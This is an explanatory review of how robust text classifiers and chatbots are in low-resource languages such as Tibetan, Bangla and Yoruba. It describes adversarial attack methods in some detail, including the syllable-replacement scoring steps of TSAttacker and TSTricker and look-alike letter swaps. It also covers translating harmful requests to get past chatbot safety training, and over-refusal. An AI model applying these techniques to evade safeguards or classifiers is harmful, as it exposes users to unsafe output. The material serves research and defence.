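# Robustness of language technology in low-resource languages: how it is tested, why it lags behind English, and what can be done

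## What do robustness and "low-resource language" mean?

Robustness is how well language software keeps behaving correctly when its input changes, whether by accident (a typing mistake, an unusual spelling) or because someone is trying to make it fail. Researchers attack, harden and safety-test such software mostly in English, but people use it in hundreds of languages. For speakers of Yoruba or Bangla, the only available evidence about a system may be a good test result in English, which can be a poor guide to how the system behaves in their language.

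The two kinds of system relevant here are text classifiers and large language models. A text classifier gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are classifiers, as are programs that sort news headlines by topic or comments into positive, neutral and negative. A large language model is more general. It is a neural network that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and it can write replies, translate or summarize. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a large language model with further training.

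Part of that further training is safety training, which *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) describes as teaching a model to recognize and refuse harmful requests. Developers usually give the model examples of safe answers to imitate, reward it for the kind of answer that human raters prefer, and have testers provoke it into misbehaving so that they can fix what the testers find (red-teaming). These methods don't work perfectly, so companies often add a second layer of protection when they release a product. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes that layer as classifiers or guardrails that make harmful outputs harder to obtain. A common form is a guard model, a separate model that checks requests or answers and flags the harmful ones. Because it attaches labels such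 as "safe" or "unsafe", a guard model is itself a text classifier and can fail in the same ways as other classifiers.

### Keeping the right label

Let F be a classifier and x a text that it correctly labels y, so that F(x) = y. An adversarial example is an altered text x′ that means the same as x to a human reader, yet F(x′) is not y. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Tibetan, defines the altered text as x′ = x + δ, where δ is a change too slight for a reader to notice or mind. The classifier computes a probability for every label and outputs the label with the highest one, so an attacker only has to make one wrong label more probable than the right one, even if the classifier is not confident in it.

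Changing one or two letters can be enough to flip a classifier's label. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a film review line, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", which a classifier labels positive. Swapping two letters to make "beuatiful" turns the label negative, as does dropping the "o" from "downbeat". Pruthi and colleagues changed only the inner letters of words at least four letters long, because psychologists had found that people can easily read words jumbled in this way. A single edit per sentence, chosen to do the most damage, reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on the language model BERT from 90.3% to 45.8%, about the same as guessing at random between the two labels. Spammers have long used the same trick against email filters.

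The most important condition in the definition is that the edit must preserve meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" in "this was a good movie", an example from *HotFlip* (2017), the label should change too, so a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. This condition is hard to check. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Bangla sentiment classifiers, required the original and altered sentences to score at least 0.7 on an automatic measure of similarity, and its word-swapping attack could change at most a fifth of the words. Cao and colleagues had three people rate each altered Tibetan text from 1 to 5, and kept it only if all three gave it a 4 or 5. The AdvGLUE paper, which introduced an English benchmark, had reported that around 90% of the examples from its automatic attacks either changed the meaning or divided the human judges, and Cao and colleagues came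 to the same conclusion in Tibetan. A study that skips the human check will probably count as successful attacks many texts that a person would also have relabeled.

For a classifier, the attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that an attack turns wrong. In the film-review experiment, accuracy dropped by 44.5 points from 90.3, an attack success rate of about 49%. The rate excludes texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack, which can make a weak classifier look better than it is. This matters for languages in which classifiers start from lower accuracy. For example, if one classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly and an attack flips 30 of them, its attack success rate is 33%. If another gets 60 right and loses 15, its rate is only 25%, but it labels 45 texts correctly after the attack, compared with 60 for the first.

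### Refusing in every language

The second kind of robustness applies to chatbots, and the change to the input is its language. If someone makes the same harmful request in English and then in Yoruba, without misspelling or disguising it, a robust chatbot refuses both times. The unsafe response rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The cross-lingual safety gap is a model's unsafe response rate in another language minus its rate in English for the same requests.

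*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English. When the same requests were machine-translated into five other languages, it gave five to eight unsafe answers per language, 35 out of 375 in all. The unsafe response rates are therefore 0% and 9.3%, a gap of 9.3 percentage points. These numbers are rough because zero in 75 is compatible with a true English rate of up to about 4%, and because a guard model graded the answers without native speakers to check it.

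The refusal rate is the share of requests that a chatbot declines to answer. Safety training is meant to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests, but refusing harmless ones is a fault, which researchers call over-refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, because a drop in refusals might otherwise just mean that the model follows instructions badly in the language being tested.

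A chatbot can reply to a harmful request without either refusing it or giving a harmful answer, so the refusal and harmful-answer rates need not add up to 100%. When Anyanwu and colleagues put harmful requests in English to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, it refused 69% of them and gave harmful answers to 13%. The other 18% got replies that could be harmless or beside the point, so researchers also track a comprehension rate, the share of requests that the model evidently understood. Anyanwu and colleagues also report harmful answers as a share of only the requests that the model did not refuse, which raises the figure from 13% to 41%.

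"Attack success rate" has two meanings in this literature, and figures for one cannot be compared with figures for the other. Ahmed and colleagues use the term for flipped labels, in the sense given above for classifiers. Anyanwu and colleagues use it for the unsafe response rate, as do Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) in *How I Aligned Your Model*. The most effective attack that Ahmed and colleagues tried on Bangla classifiers had a success rate of 54.2%, which means that more than half of the correct sentiment labels flipped after a program searched, text by text, for a substitution that would work. Anyanwu and colleagues report 60% for the chatbot model Aya 101 in English, which means that the model gave harmful answers to 60 of every 100 harmful requests when the testers sent each one once, in plain words.

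### Data, not speakers

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few datasets or tools, however many people speak it. Bangla, also called Bengali, has more than 230 million speakers, but Ahmed and colleagues class it as low-resource for their purposes because it lacks the lexical databases and paraphrase collections that English attack research relies on. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) lists Bangla with 272 million speakers, including second-language speakers, and 0.093% of the web text counted. Dutch has 30 million speakers and 2.06% of the text, or about 200 times as much per speaker.

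Researchers mostly decide which languages count as low-resource in one of two ways. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labeled datasets in two large catalogs and the number of Wikipedia pages, which serves as a proxy for the amount of unlabeled text. Training a classifier requires labeled data, meaning texts that people have annotated with the right answers, while the first and largest stage of training a language model requires only unlabeled text. Class 5, "The Winners", holds seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0, "The Left-Behinds", holds 2,191 languages with about a billion speakers in total and almost no data of either kind. The classes in between capture differences that a single scale would hide. A class 3 language, for example, has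 a strong presence on the web but few labeled datasets.

The other method classifies a language by its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train language models. A language with more than 1% of the archive counts as high-resource, one with 0.1% to 1% as medium-resource, and one below 0.1% as low-resource. Lai and colleagues add an "extremely low" tier below 0.01%. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that English made up 43.37% of an early 2025 crawl, Arabic 0.66%, Hindi 0.20% and Yoruba 0.0009%. That is close to 50,000 English pages for every page in Yoruba, which some 42 million people speak.

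Crawl share is a convenient measure, since companies rarely publish what is in their training data, but it is imprecise. The archive's statistics come from a program that recognizes only 160 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and each page counts only toward its main language. A page that mixes Bangla and English, as many Bangla speakers do when they write, counts as one or the other.

The two methods do not always agree, and neither do researchers who use the same one. *Lost in Translation* (2023), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy organization, and *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025), a study of how models learn from multilingual examples, have tier lists of their own. Three widely spoken languages come out like this:

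| | Bengali | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues (classes 0 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Lai and colleagues | low | medium | high |
| *Lost in Translation* | medium | medium | medium |
| *Blessing of Multilinguality* | low | high | low |

Some of the disagreement comes only from where the cut-offs are set. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) has two tiers divided at 0.1%, so Korean, with about 0.65% of the archive, counts as high-resource. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) starts its medium tier at 0.01%, which would take Bengali out of the low tier. Languages' shares of the archive also change. Bengali was just under 0.1% in the figures that Lai and colleagues used but had passed that threshold by the November 2024 crawl, so *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation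 Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) lists it as medium-resource.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers on low-resource languages and found no consensus on what the term means. Lack of data was the most common criterion, though some papers meant labeled data and others meant any text online. Other criteria included a shortage of native speakers or trained researchers, missing software, exclusion from schools and government, and speakers having little say in what gets built. A language can be better off than another by one criterion and worse off by a different one. Joshi and colleagues put both Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, in class 1. Cherokee has better digital support, even though it has around 2,000 speakers and Kalaallisut has about 50,000.

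The low-resource group in the study by Aziz and colleagues consists of Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. *Blessing of Multilinguality* counts Vietnamese, Thai and Bengali as low-resource too. Readers can learn little about robustness in one group from an average over the other, so they need to know which languages a claim about "low-resource languages" covers.

### Unequal protection

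Two people can get different protection from the same chatbot because one writes in English and the other in Yoruba. That makes a difference in robustness a question of fairness as well as security. An attacker with a translation tool can exploit a weakness in any language, so the weakness endangers even people who have never heard that language. It is also unfair to ordinary users, since someone asking in their own language can receive less protection than someone asking in English, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out. Neuwinger and colleagues say both that users of low-resource languages are the least protected and that their languages make misuse easy.

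Fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other. A company could close the security hole by making its chatbot refuse nearly every request in a language the company cannot check, but the chatbot would then be of very little use to speakers of that language.

Protection is also unequal among languages above the 0.1% line. *RedVox* (2026), a test of eight speech models in five languages, found unsafe responses in 5.1% of cases in English and 10.0% in the other languages, which include French and Spanish. Open models account for most of that difference, and the proprietary models had unsafe response rates of 3.1% or less overall, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on which product a person uses.

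## How much of the research is done in English, and why?

Most research on the safety and security of language systems studies English. Two surveys from 2025 measured the imbalance by reviewing papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies these systems. Both used publications of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, and both stop in 2024. Later reviews, which include work from 2025 and 2026, list many more studies of other languages, but few that examine any one language in depth.

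### Two counts up to 2024

For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues read nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contain "safe" or "safety". They excluded the 28% that were not about the safety of language models and sorted the rest by language. English-only papers outnumbered all other papers by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as many papers as English. The sorting seems dependable, because when two people separately labeled sets of 20 papers, their agreement averaged 0.80 or higher on every question, where 1 is perfect.

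The gap grew from 5 to 83 partly because the whole field grew. If 70% of papers were English-only every year, the gap would be 4 in a year with 10 papers and 40 in a year with 100. Yong and colleagues report that English-only work also accounted for a disproportionate share of the growth, but that can't be inferred from the two gap figures alone.

They also checked whether authors name the language they study. Authors who worked on other languages always named them. In 50.6% of the English-only papers, the authors never mention English, so the annotators had to work out the language from the datasets. Readers can easily assume that results from such a paper hold for every language.

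In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on security, meaning deliberate attacks and defenses against them. They found the papers by searching for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor" (a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model). English appears in 97% of the papers. The sample covers 22 languages, but 16 of those appear in only one paper each, and four papers account for all 16. Only one paper engaged with what Lent and colleagues call a truly low-resource language, an earlier paper by Cao's team on attacking Tibetan classifiers. That count leaves out Swahili and Tamil, which each appear in a paper that tested several languages at once.

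Both counts depend on their search terms. The safety count misses a study of abusive language in Nepali if its abstract doesn't include the word "safety", and both counts could miss a paper that describes its subject only as "robustness". Lent and colleagues checked the coverage of their 80-paper sample by following citations from 11 widely cited papers to 223,078 later ones, which they filtered down to 2,782 on security. About 200 of those had appeared at ACL venues, and 70 of these were in the sample, so it covers roughly a third of the ACL work on the subject.

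The choice of venue could bias the results in either direction. Yong and colleagues picked ACL venues because they believe these cover more languages than the big machine-learning conferences. If so, the true imbalance is larger than their count suggests. But a search of ACL publications misses almost everything researchers publish in Chinese, Arabic or Portuguese, which could make the imbalance look larger than it is.

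Safety research may not focus on English much more than the rest of NLP does. Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, had a language model identify the languages studied in 7,906 papers from NLP conferences between 2023 and 2025. About 78% studied only English and 4% studied one other language. For safety datasets, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which 113 of 144, or 78.5%, were exclusively in English. The match is only suggestive, because one figure counts papers and the other counts datasets. Yong and colleagues suspect that the inequality is worse in safety research than elsewhere in NLP. These figures don't support that, but they don't rule it out.

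### More languages, little depth

Work on other languages has grown since those counts. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025 and found that the number per quarter began to climb in late 2023. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026) started from about 1,500 database records and ended with 50 relevant studies. The review describes safety tests for Kazakh, for the languages of Singapore and Indonesia, and for a dozen Indian languages. But both reviews left out English-only papers, so they can't show whether the English share of the research has fallen.

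The new work is spread thinly. Krasnodębska and colleagues found 111 languages in the datasets they reviewed. Chinese appears 22 times, French 19 and Italian 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear once each. They also sorted the datasets by the six classes of Joshi and colleagues, which run from the best-resourced languages (class 5) to those with almost no data (class 0):

| Class of language | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
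|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with at least one such language | 89.7% | 69.2% | 48.7% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 7.7% |

A dataset counts toward a class if it contains at least one language from that class, so even the 7.7% is a poor guide to how many of the 2,191 languages in class 0 anyone has tested. The review probably understates how deeply individual languages have been studied, though, because it excludes papers that focus on one language.

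Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks (fixed sets of test items used to compare models) published between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 27 test safety, and only 7 of those 27 focus on low-resource languages. Eighteen of the 27 use only the standard written form of each language and leave out dialects and code-switching (mixing languages within an utterance). Speakers of the languages wrote all of the material for just 8 of the 37. This figure is approximate because a second scorer agreed only weakly with the first on how far each benchmark uses native material (0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

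Some researchers now study a single language other than English in depth. Six of the 27 safety benchmarks each cover just one such language (Arabic, Bengali, Chinese or Polish). *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) introduces a test for Taiwanese Mandarin and cites the count by Yong and colleagues as a reason for the work. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) introduces one for Albanian.

African languages are further behind. Lemofouet and colleagues name three benchmarks for them, and Mustafa and Wu describe another, AfriHate, with about 75,000 items in 15 African languages. But Africa has more than 2,000 languages. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) ranked 58 of them by how ready they are to go into a safety benchmark now, and judged 15 "fully ready", among them Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. A language counts as ready if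 it has enough text, translation quality, speakers and government policy behind it to make a benchmark practical, even if no one has built one.

Safety researchers now study more languages than the word "neglected" suggests, but they still study only a few in depth.

### Missing tools

Researchers offer several explanations for the imbalance, some based on counts and others only guesses. None of the reviews estimates how many more studies there would be if a given obstacle disappeared, so even a well-documented obstacle's effect on the amount of research is an inference.

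One explanation is that attack methods for classifiers rely on English resources. A typical word-swapping attack finds the words that most affect the classifier's decision, replaces them with synonyms from a database such as WordNet, and checks that the sentence still means the same. The check uses a sentence encoder, a program that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Other attacks reword whole sentences with programs trained on large collections of paraphrases. Ahmed and colleagues say that most languages have few or none of these resources, but they base this on experience with Bangla and do not measure it across languages.

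*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that most word-level attacks use one of two similarity measures tested in English, and that both often miss changes in meaning, such as a word replaced by its opposite. These encoder-based checks are likely to be even less reliable in languages with less text to train an encoder on.

Researchers can remove this obstacle, but mostly one language at a time. Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020), in *TextAttack*, mention an English attack that works in French once its English WordNet is replaced with a French one. *Expanding Scope* (2023) adapted English attacks to Chinese by adding a program that splits text into words, since Chinese doesn't put spaces between them, and new rules for which substitutions are allowed. According to the paper, the same approach should work for other languages. Multilingual models have also made some resources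 less necessary. For their Bangla attack, Ahmed and colleagues used LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, to check meaning and a multilingual language model to suggest replacement words, so they didn't need a synonym database.

Ready-made attacks may widen the gap between research on English and research on other languages. TextAttack combines attacks from more than 15 papers, and anyone testing an English classifier can run them without writing new ones. Ahmed and colleagues compare their Bangla attacks with five earlier methods. Four were made for English, and the fifth was made for translation between English and French or German. Cao and colleagues developed three attacks of their own for Tibetan. The extra work of developing attacks plausibly keeps people from studying other languages, but nobody has measured the effect.

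Missing tools cannot explain the whole imbalance. To test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, researchers need requests in the right language but no synonym database. Yet Yong and colleagues found the largest disparities in work on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on jailbreaking (getting models to ignore their safety training), which mostly concerns chatbots. Chinese gets only about a tenth as many papers as English, even though it has abundant text and attacks adapted to the language.

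### People, money and translation

Chatbot tests need people who speak the language well and can judge what is harmful in it. Mustafa and Wu collected examples of the resources this takes. AfriHate required more than 20 institutions and outside funding. Adapting the material for RTP-LX, a test of toxic language in 28 languages, required professionals who were paid between 19 and 54 US dollars an hour. Money does not guarantee balanced data. AraSafe's 12,000 prompts came from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

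The costs are documented, but the reason for the shortage is a matter of judgment. Mustafa and Wu think that people with the right expertise live in many places, but that institutions to organize and pay them are scarce. Their sample fits this view. Nine of its ten benchmarks of general ability, such as reading and reasoning, focus on low-resource languages, compared with 7 of its 27 safety benchmarks, so the teams behind those nine evidently found speakers. The comparison is loose because Mustafa and Wu chose the ten as examples of method and did not sample them at random. Azime and colleagues also point to weak institutions. They found that 12 of 54 African countries had a national AI policy, and their questionnaire respondents mostly described government support as minimal or unclear.

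Native material is expensive, so researchers often translate English tests instead. MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful requests, consists of 315 English prompts translated into nine other languages. PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, was trained on 1.91 million examples, 77% of them machine-translated. Only 2 of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed are entirely translated, but another 25 mix native, translated and machine-written material. In 2026, Lemofouet and colleagues still called translation the main way of making datasets.

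Translation is probably the main reason why the number of languages covered has grown faster than the depth of the work in each. It lets a small team add a language cheaply, but the questions are still ones that someone thought of in English. IndoSafety, a test written for Indonesia, has seven categories of harm that the standard lists lack, including regional separatism and distortions of the national philosophy, Pancasila. Translation also introduces mistakes. LinguaSafe found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones, and needed model-assisted rewriting and human correction to reduce the rates to 12% and 3%. When SafetyBench tried using ChatGPT to translate unsafe material, the model refused to translate some of it and altered some of the rest.

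Some newer projects combine translation with local material. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still starts from an older English collection, Do-Not-Answer, but pairs literal translations into Twi, Amharic, Hausa and Swahili with versions adapted to local culture. Researchers can use the pairs to test whether a model fails because of the language or because of the local content.

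The languages with the least text benefit least from this shortcut, because machine translation works badly in them. African languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a collection of more than 4 billion non-English web documents used to train models. Azime and colleagues compared 14 African languages and found that GPT-4o tended to come closer to its English performance in languages with more text in FineWeb2. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. They advise caution because they compared so few languages. Few other steps in the chain of causes have been measured, and this result is only a correlation.

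Earlier benchmarks also influence which languages get new ones. Azime and colleagues placed every African language missing from FLORES-200, a translation test in about 200 languages, in their lowest category, except Nigerian Pidgin. They did this because they could not compare a language with the others without a common test. But if funders follow the ranking, new benchmarks will go to languages that already have one.

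### Batches, workshops and reviewers

When researchers study the safety of models in a smaller language, they usually cover many other languages in the same paper. In the papers surveyed by Yong and colleagues, English mostly appears alone, while Arabic, Spanish, Swahili and Telugu appear mainly in papers that cover many languages. Afrikaans appears in one paper, alongside about 30 other languages. A paper on that many languages can report a score for each, but it has little room to explain why a model fails in Afrikaans or what Afrikaans speakers would find harmful.

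In a footnote, Yong and colleagues suggest that this pattern may arise because reviewers prefer papers on many languages to papers on one language other than English. They could not test this because they had only published papers. They did find that safety papers on a single non-English language were 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear in workshops, which are smaller and usually less prestigious than the main conferences. For example, if 20% of English-only papers appeared in workshops, about 29% of papers on a single non-English language would. Yong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these papers face a higher barrier at the main conferences. But authors might also choose a specialized workshop because the people most interested in their language will be there, and the count does not distinguish between these explanations.

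Barkhordar and colleagues have since tested part of the idea on NLP papers in general. They looked for comments in which a reviewer criticizes or praises a paper for its choice of language instead of its quality. A request to test a method in English is unfair if the paper is about Korean grammar and claims nothing about other languages, but fair if the paper claims that the method works in any language. Human experts used this standard to label 529 review excerpts, and the language model that agreed with them most then labeled 15,645 whole reviews.

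The model flagged comments as biased in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single non-English language and in 0.4% of reviews of English papers. Counting only unfair criticism, and not undeserved praise, the rates are about 10.5% and 0.35%, still a thirtyfold difference. For papers that name several languages, the rate is about 2.7%, which fits the suggestion that reviewers treat such papers more kindly. In the excerpts that the experts labeled, 62% of the unfair criticisms were that the authors had not shown that their results held in other languages, although the authors had never claimed that they did.

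Safety research on languages other than English may be especially likely to draw such complaints. Of the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues surveyed, 86% only benchmark models, and unfair criticism was about three times as common in reviews of papers presenting datasets and benchmarks (2.2%) as in reviews of papers presenting new models or algorithms (0.7%).

That makes reviewer bias the best-measured of the explanations that began as guesses, but its effect on what gets published is still unknown. Most reviews of non-English papers contained no biased comment, and an unfair remark does not necessarily lead to a rejection. Public review data also come mostly from accepted papers, so if biased reviews do get papers rejected, many of those reviews are missing from the data and the true rates of biased reviews are higher. Measuring the effect would require the conferences' confidential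 records of rejected papers, sorted by the language each paper studied.

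## How easily are text classifiers fooled in Tibetan, Bangla and Arabic?

Tibetan, Bangla and Arabic text classifiers are easy to fool if a program can query them repeatedly until it finds an edit that works. The strongest attack on Tibetan classifiers changed the labels of more than nine in ten texts, and swapping look-alike letters reduced one Arabic classifier's accuracy from 94% to zero. These figures probably overstate the problem, because for most of the altered texts nobody checked whether a human reader would still choose the original label. They also don't show that classifiers in these languages are easier to fool than English ones, since none of the studies ran the same test in English.

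### Replacing Tibetan syllables

Tibetan script has 30 consonant letters and 4 vowel letters, which combine into syllables. A mark called a tsheg separates syllables, and a word consists of one or more syllables. A program can therefore find syllables easily, but it needs a separate tool to find where words begin and end.

Xi Cao's team at Tibet University has built three attacks that replace syllables, which differ mainly in where the replacements come from. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2023) introduced TSAttacker, which chooses replacements using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a syllable, and syllables that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. TSAttacker has embeddings for 7,652 syllables and accepts a replacement if the angle between its embedding and the original's is at most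 45 degrees. Raising the limit to 60 degrees made more attacks succeed but allowed replacements that were less similar to the originals.

*Multi-Granularity Tibetan Textual Adversarial Attack Method Based on Masked Language Model* (Cao, Qun and colleagues, 2024) describes TSTricker, which takes replacements from language models trained to fill in blanks. It hides a syllable or a word and collects the model's 50 most likely predictions. These fit the sentence but may not preserve its meaning ("good" and "bad" both fit the blank in "the film was ___"). The third attack, TSCheater, takes replacements from a database of Tibetan syllables that look alike. It relies on readers recognizing the original despite the change, as English readers do with "beuatiful".

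TSAttacker and TSTricker choose among the candidates in the same way. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to its original label y for the text x.

1. For each syllable, the program tries every candidate and keeps the one that lowers P(y|x) the most. Call that drop ΔP*.
2. It blanks out the syllable and records how far the probability falls. This number, S, measures how much the classifier relies on the syllable.
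3. It gives the syllable the score H = softmax(S) × ΔP*, where softmax turns the S values of all the syllables into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It makes the replacements in order of score and stops as soon as the label changes.

The program TSTricker needs the classifier's probabilities but no access to its inner workings. In one example, a classifier put a news title about traveling in Tibet under tourism, with a probability of 99.6%. After TSTricker altered the word for "traveling", the classifier put the title under politics, with a probability of 55%.

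Both attacks were tested on classifiers built from CINO, a multilingual language model for minority languages in China. TSAttacker reduced the accuracy of the base-size model from 74.3% to 51.9% on sentiment and from 67.3% to 30.9% on news titles. The titles average 16 syllables, of which the attack changed an average of 1.6. The syllable version of TSTricker reduced the same model's accuracy to 27.0% on sentiment and 13.2% on titles.

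In these papers, Cao and colleagues count every changed label as a success, even if the classifier had labeled the text wrongly before the attack, so their success rates differ from the attack success rates used so far. For example, TSTricker changed 987 of the base-size model's labels on 1,000 sentiment sentences, which they report as 98.7%. The classifier had labeled 743 sentences correctly before the attack and 270 after it. With only two labels, changing a wrong label makes it right, so the attack must have spoiled 730 correct labels and fixed 257 wrong ones. The attack success rate is then 730 out of 743, or 98%. The same calculation lowers TSAttacker's rate from 63.8% to 58%.

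TSTricker's word-level version is about as effective, but it changes roughly two to three times as many letters. Native speakers who looked at sample texts found that only the syllable version had kept the meaning. Another attack, DAAttacker, also uses the classifier's internals and can insert, delete or replace both characters and whole syllables. The Chinese-language paper that introduces it, *面向分类任务的藏文对抗样本生成*, reports success rates above 90% on several Tibetan classifiers.

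### Testing new models on old attacks

Each of these results comes from searching for altered texts that fool one particular classifier, so it can't show how a newer model would handle the same texts. To test that, Cao and colleagues built HITL-GAT (human-in-the-loop generation of adversarial texts), a system that produces a reusable benchmark in four stages.

The team trained classifiers on two Tibetan datasets: 9,276 news titles in 12 topics, and 10,000 sentences that researchers had translated from Chinese, each labeled positive or negative. It trained one set of classifiers from an older model, Tibetan-BERT, and another from the three sizes of CINO. It then ran all three attacks on the Tibetan-BERT classifiers to generate candidate texts. A filter removed any candidate with more edits than a tenth of the text's length, and three annotators rated the rest. A score of 4 meant that a person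 looking carefully for five seconds found only a slight change in appearance or meaning, and a score of 5 meant that they found none. The texts that all three annotators accepted make up the benchmark, AdvTS. Finally, the team tested CINO on AdvTS and averaged its accuracy on titles and sentiment.

The table compares those scores with the models' accuracy on unaltered texts, again averaged over titles and sentiment:

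| CINO size | Unaltered texts | AdvTS |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.7287 | 0.5609 |
| Base | 0.7147 | 0.5572 |
| Large | 0.7507 | 0.5726 |

The accuracies on unaltered texts may be slightly too high because they come from validation data, which the team used to pick the best version of each model. AdvTS comes from separate test data, on which the base model's accuracy averages 0.7081 and the large model's 0.7305. Compared with these averages, the base model loses 15 points on AdvTS and the large one 16.

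Model size made almost no difference on AdvTS. The large model has twice as many layers as the base model (24 against 12), but it scores only 1.5 points higher, less than its lead on unaltered texts. The small model beats the base model by a fraction of a point. Cao and colleagues had already noticed with TSAttacker that robustness did not seem to depend on size. But this covers only one family of fairly small models, so it is weak evidence about today's large language models.

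A score of 0.56 is well above the 0.29 that guessing would give, but AdvTS is an easier test than a direct attack because its texts had only fooled Tibetan-BERT, and nobody had searched for edits that fool CINO. Direct TSTricker attacks on the base model left it with an average accuracy of about 0.20 over the two tasks, but no human reviewers had removed the edits that changed the meaning. CINO's accuracy under careful, meaning-preserving attacks is probably between 0.20 and 0.56.

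### Rewriting Bangla sentences

Ahmed and colleagues tested five language models on four sets of Bangla texts, mostly from social media, which range from 1,957 to 35,266 texts. The classifiers sort each text as positive, neutral or negative. Three of the five attacks in their benchmark, destroR, are new and try to preserve the meaning:

- The paraphrase attack rewrites the whole sentence with a program trained on Bangla paraphrases.
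- The back-translation attack translates the sentence into English and back again.
- The word-swap attack removes each word in turn to see which ones matter most to the classifier. It then blanks those out and has a multilingual model fill the gaps.

The other two attacks, TextFooler and BAE, come from research on English. TextFooler replaces influential words with near-synonyms found through embeddings. BAE uses a language model to fill in blanks in the text. Ahmed and colleagues used the 0.7 similarity threshold described earlier to keep altered sentences close in meaning to the originals.

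BAE succeeded 54.2% of the time even though the classifiers had already gone through adversarial training, a defense in which developers add adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Ahmed and colleagues used three versions of this defense, one with paraphrases, one with back-translations and one with examples from all the attacks. Among the other attacks, TextFooler succeeded 32.1% of the time, back-translation 21.5%, paraphrasing 15.3% and the word-swap attack only 0.2%.

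The rates differ a good deal between models. These are the percentages that remain after adversarial training, averaged over the three versions and the four datasets:

| Model | Main training languages | Paraphrase | Back-translation | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL | Indian languages | 9.2 | 12.8 | 20.6 | 40.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | About 100 languages | 15.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 | 50.5 |
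| IndicBERTv2 | Indian languages | 16.7 | 21.9 | 33.0 | 57.7 |
| BanglaBERT | Bangla | 16.3 | 23.4 | 37.4 | 58.6 |
| BanglishBERT | Bangla mixed with English | 18.9 | 26.3 | 39.6 | 64.2 |

Ahmed and colleagues expected the models made for Bangla to be the most robust, but MuRIL did best against all four attacks in the table. They attribute this to its larger stock of word pieces, the fragments into which a model splits text, but they didn't test that explanation. Training on related languages can't be the whole reason, because IndicBERTv2 had it too and did about as badly as BanglaBERT against BAE. The two Bangla models also share a training method that the others don't use, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of the method. Ahmed and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy before the attacks, so MuRIL may look robust partly because the rate leaves out texts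 that MuRIL had already misclassified.

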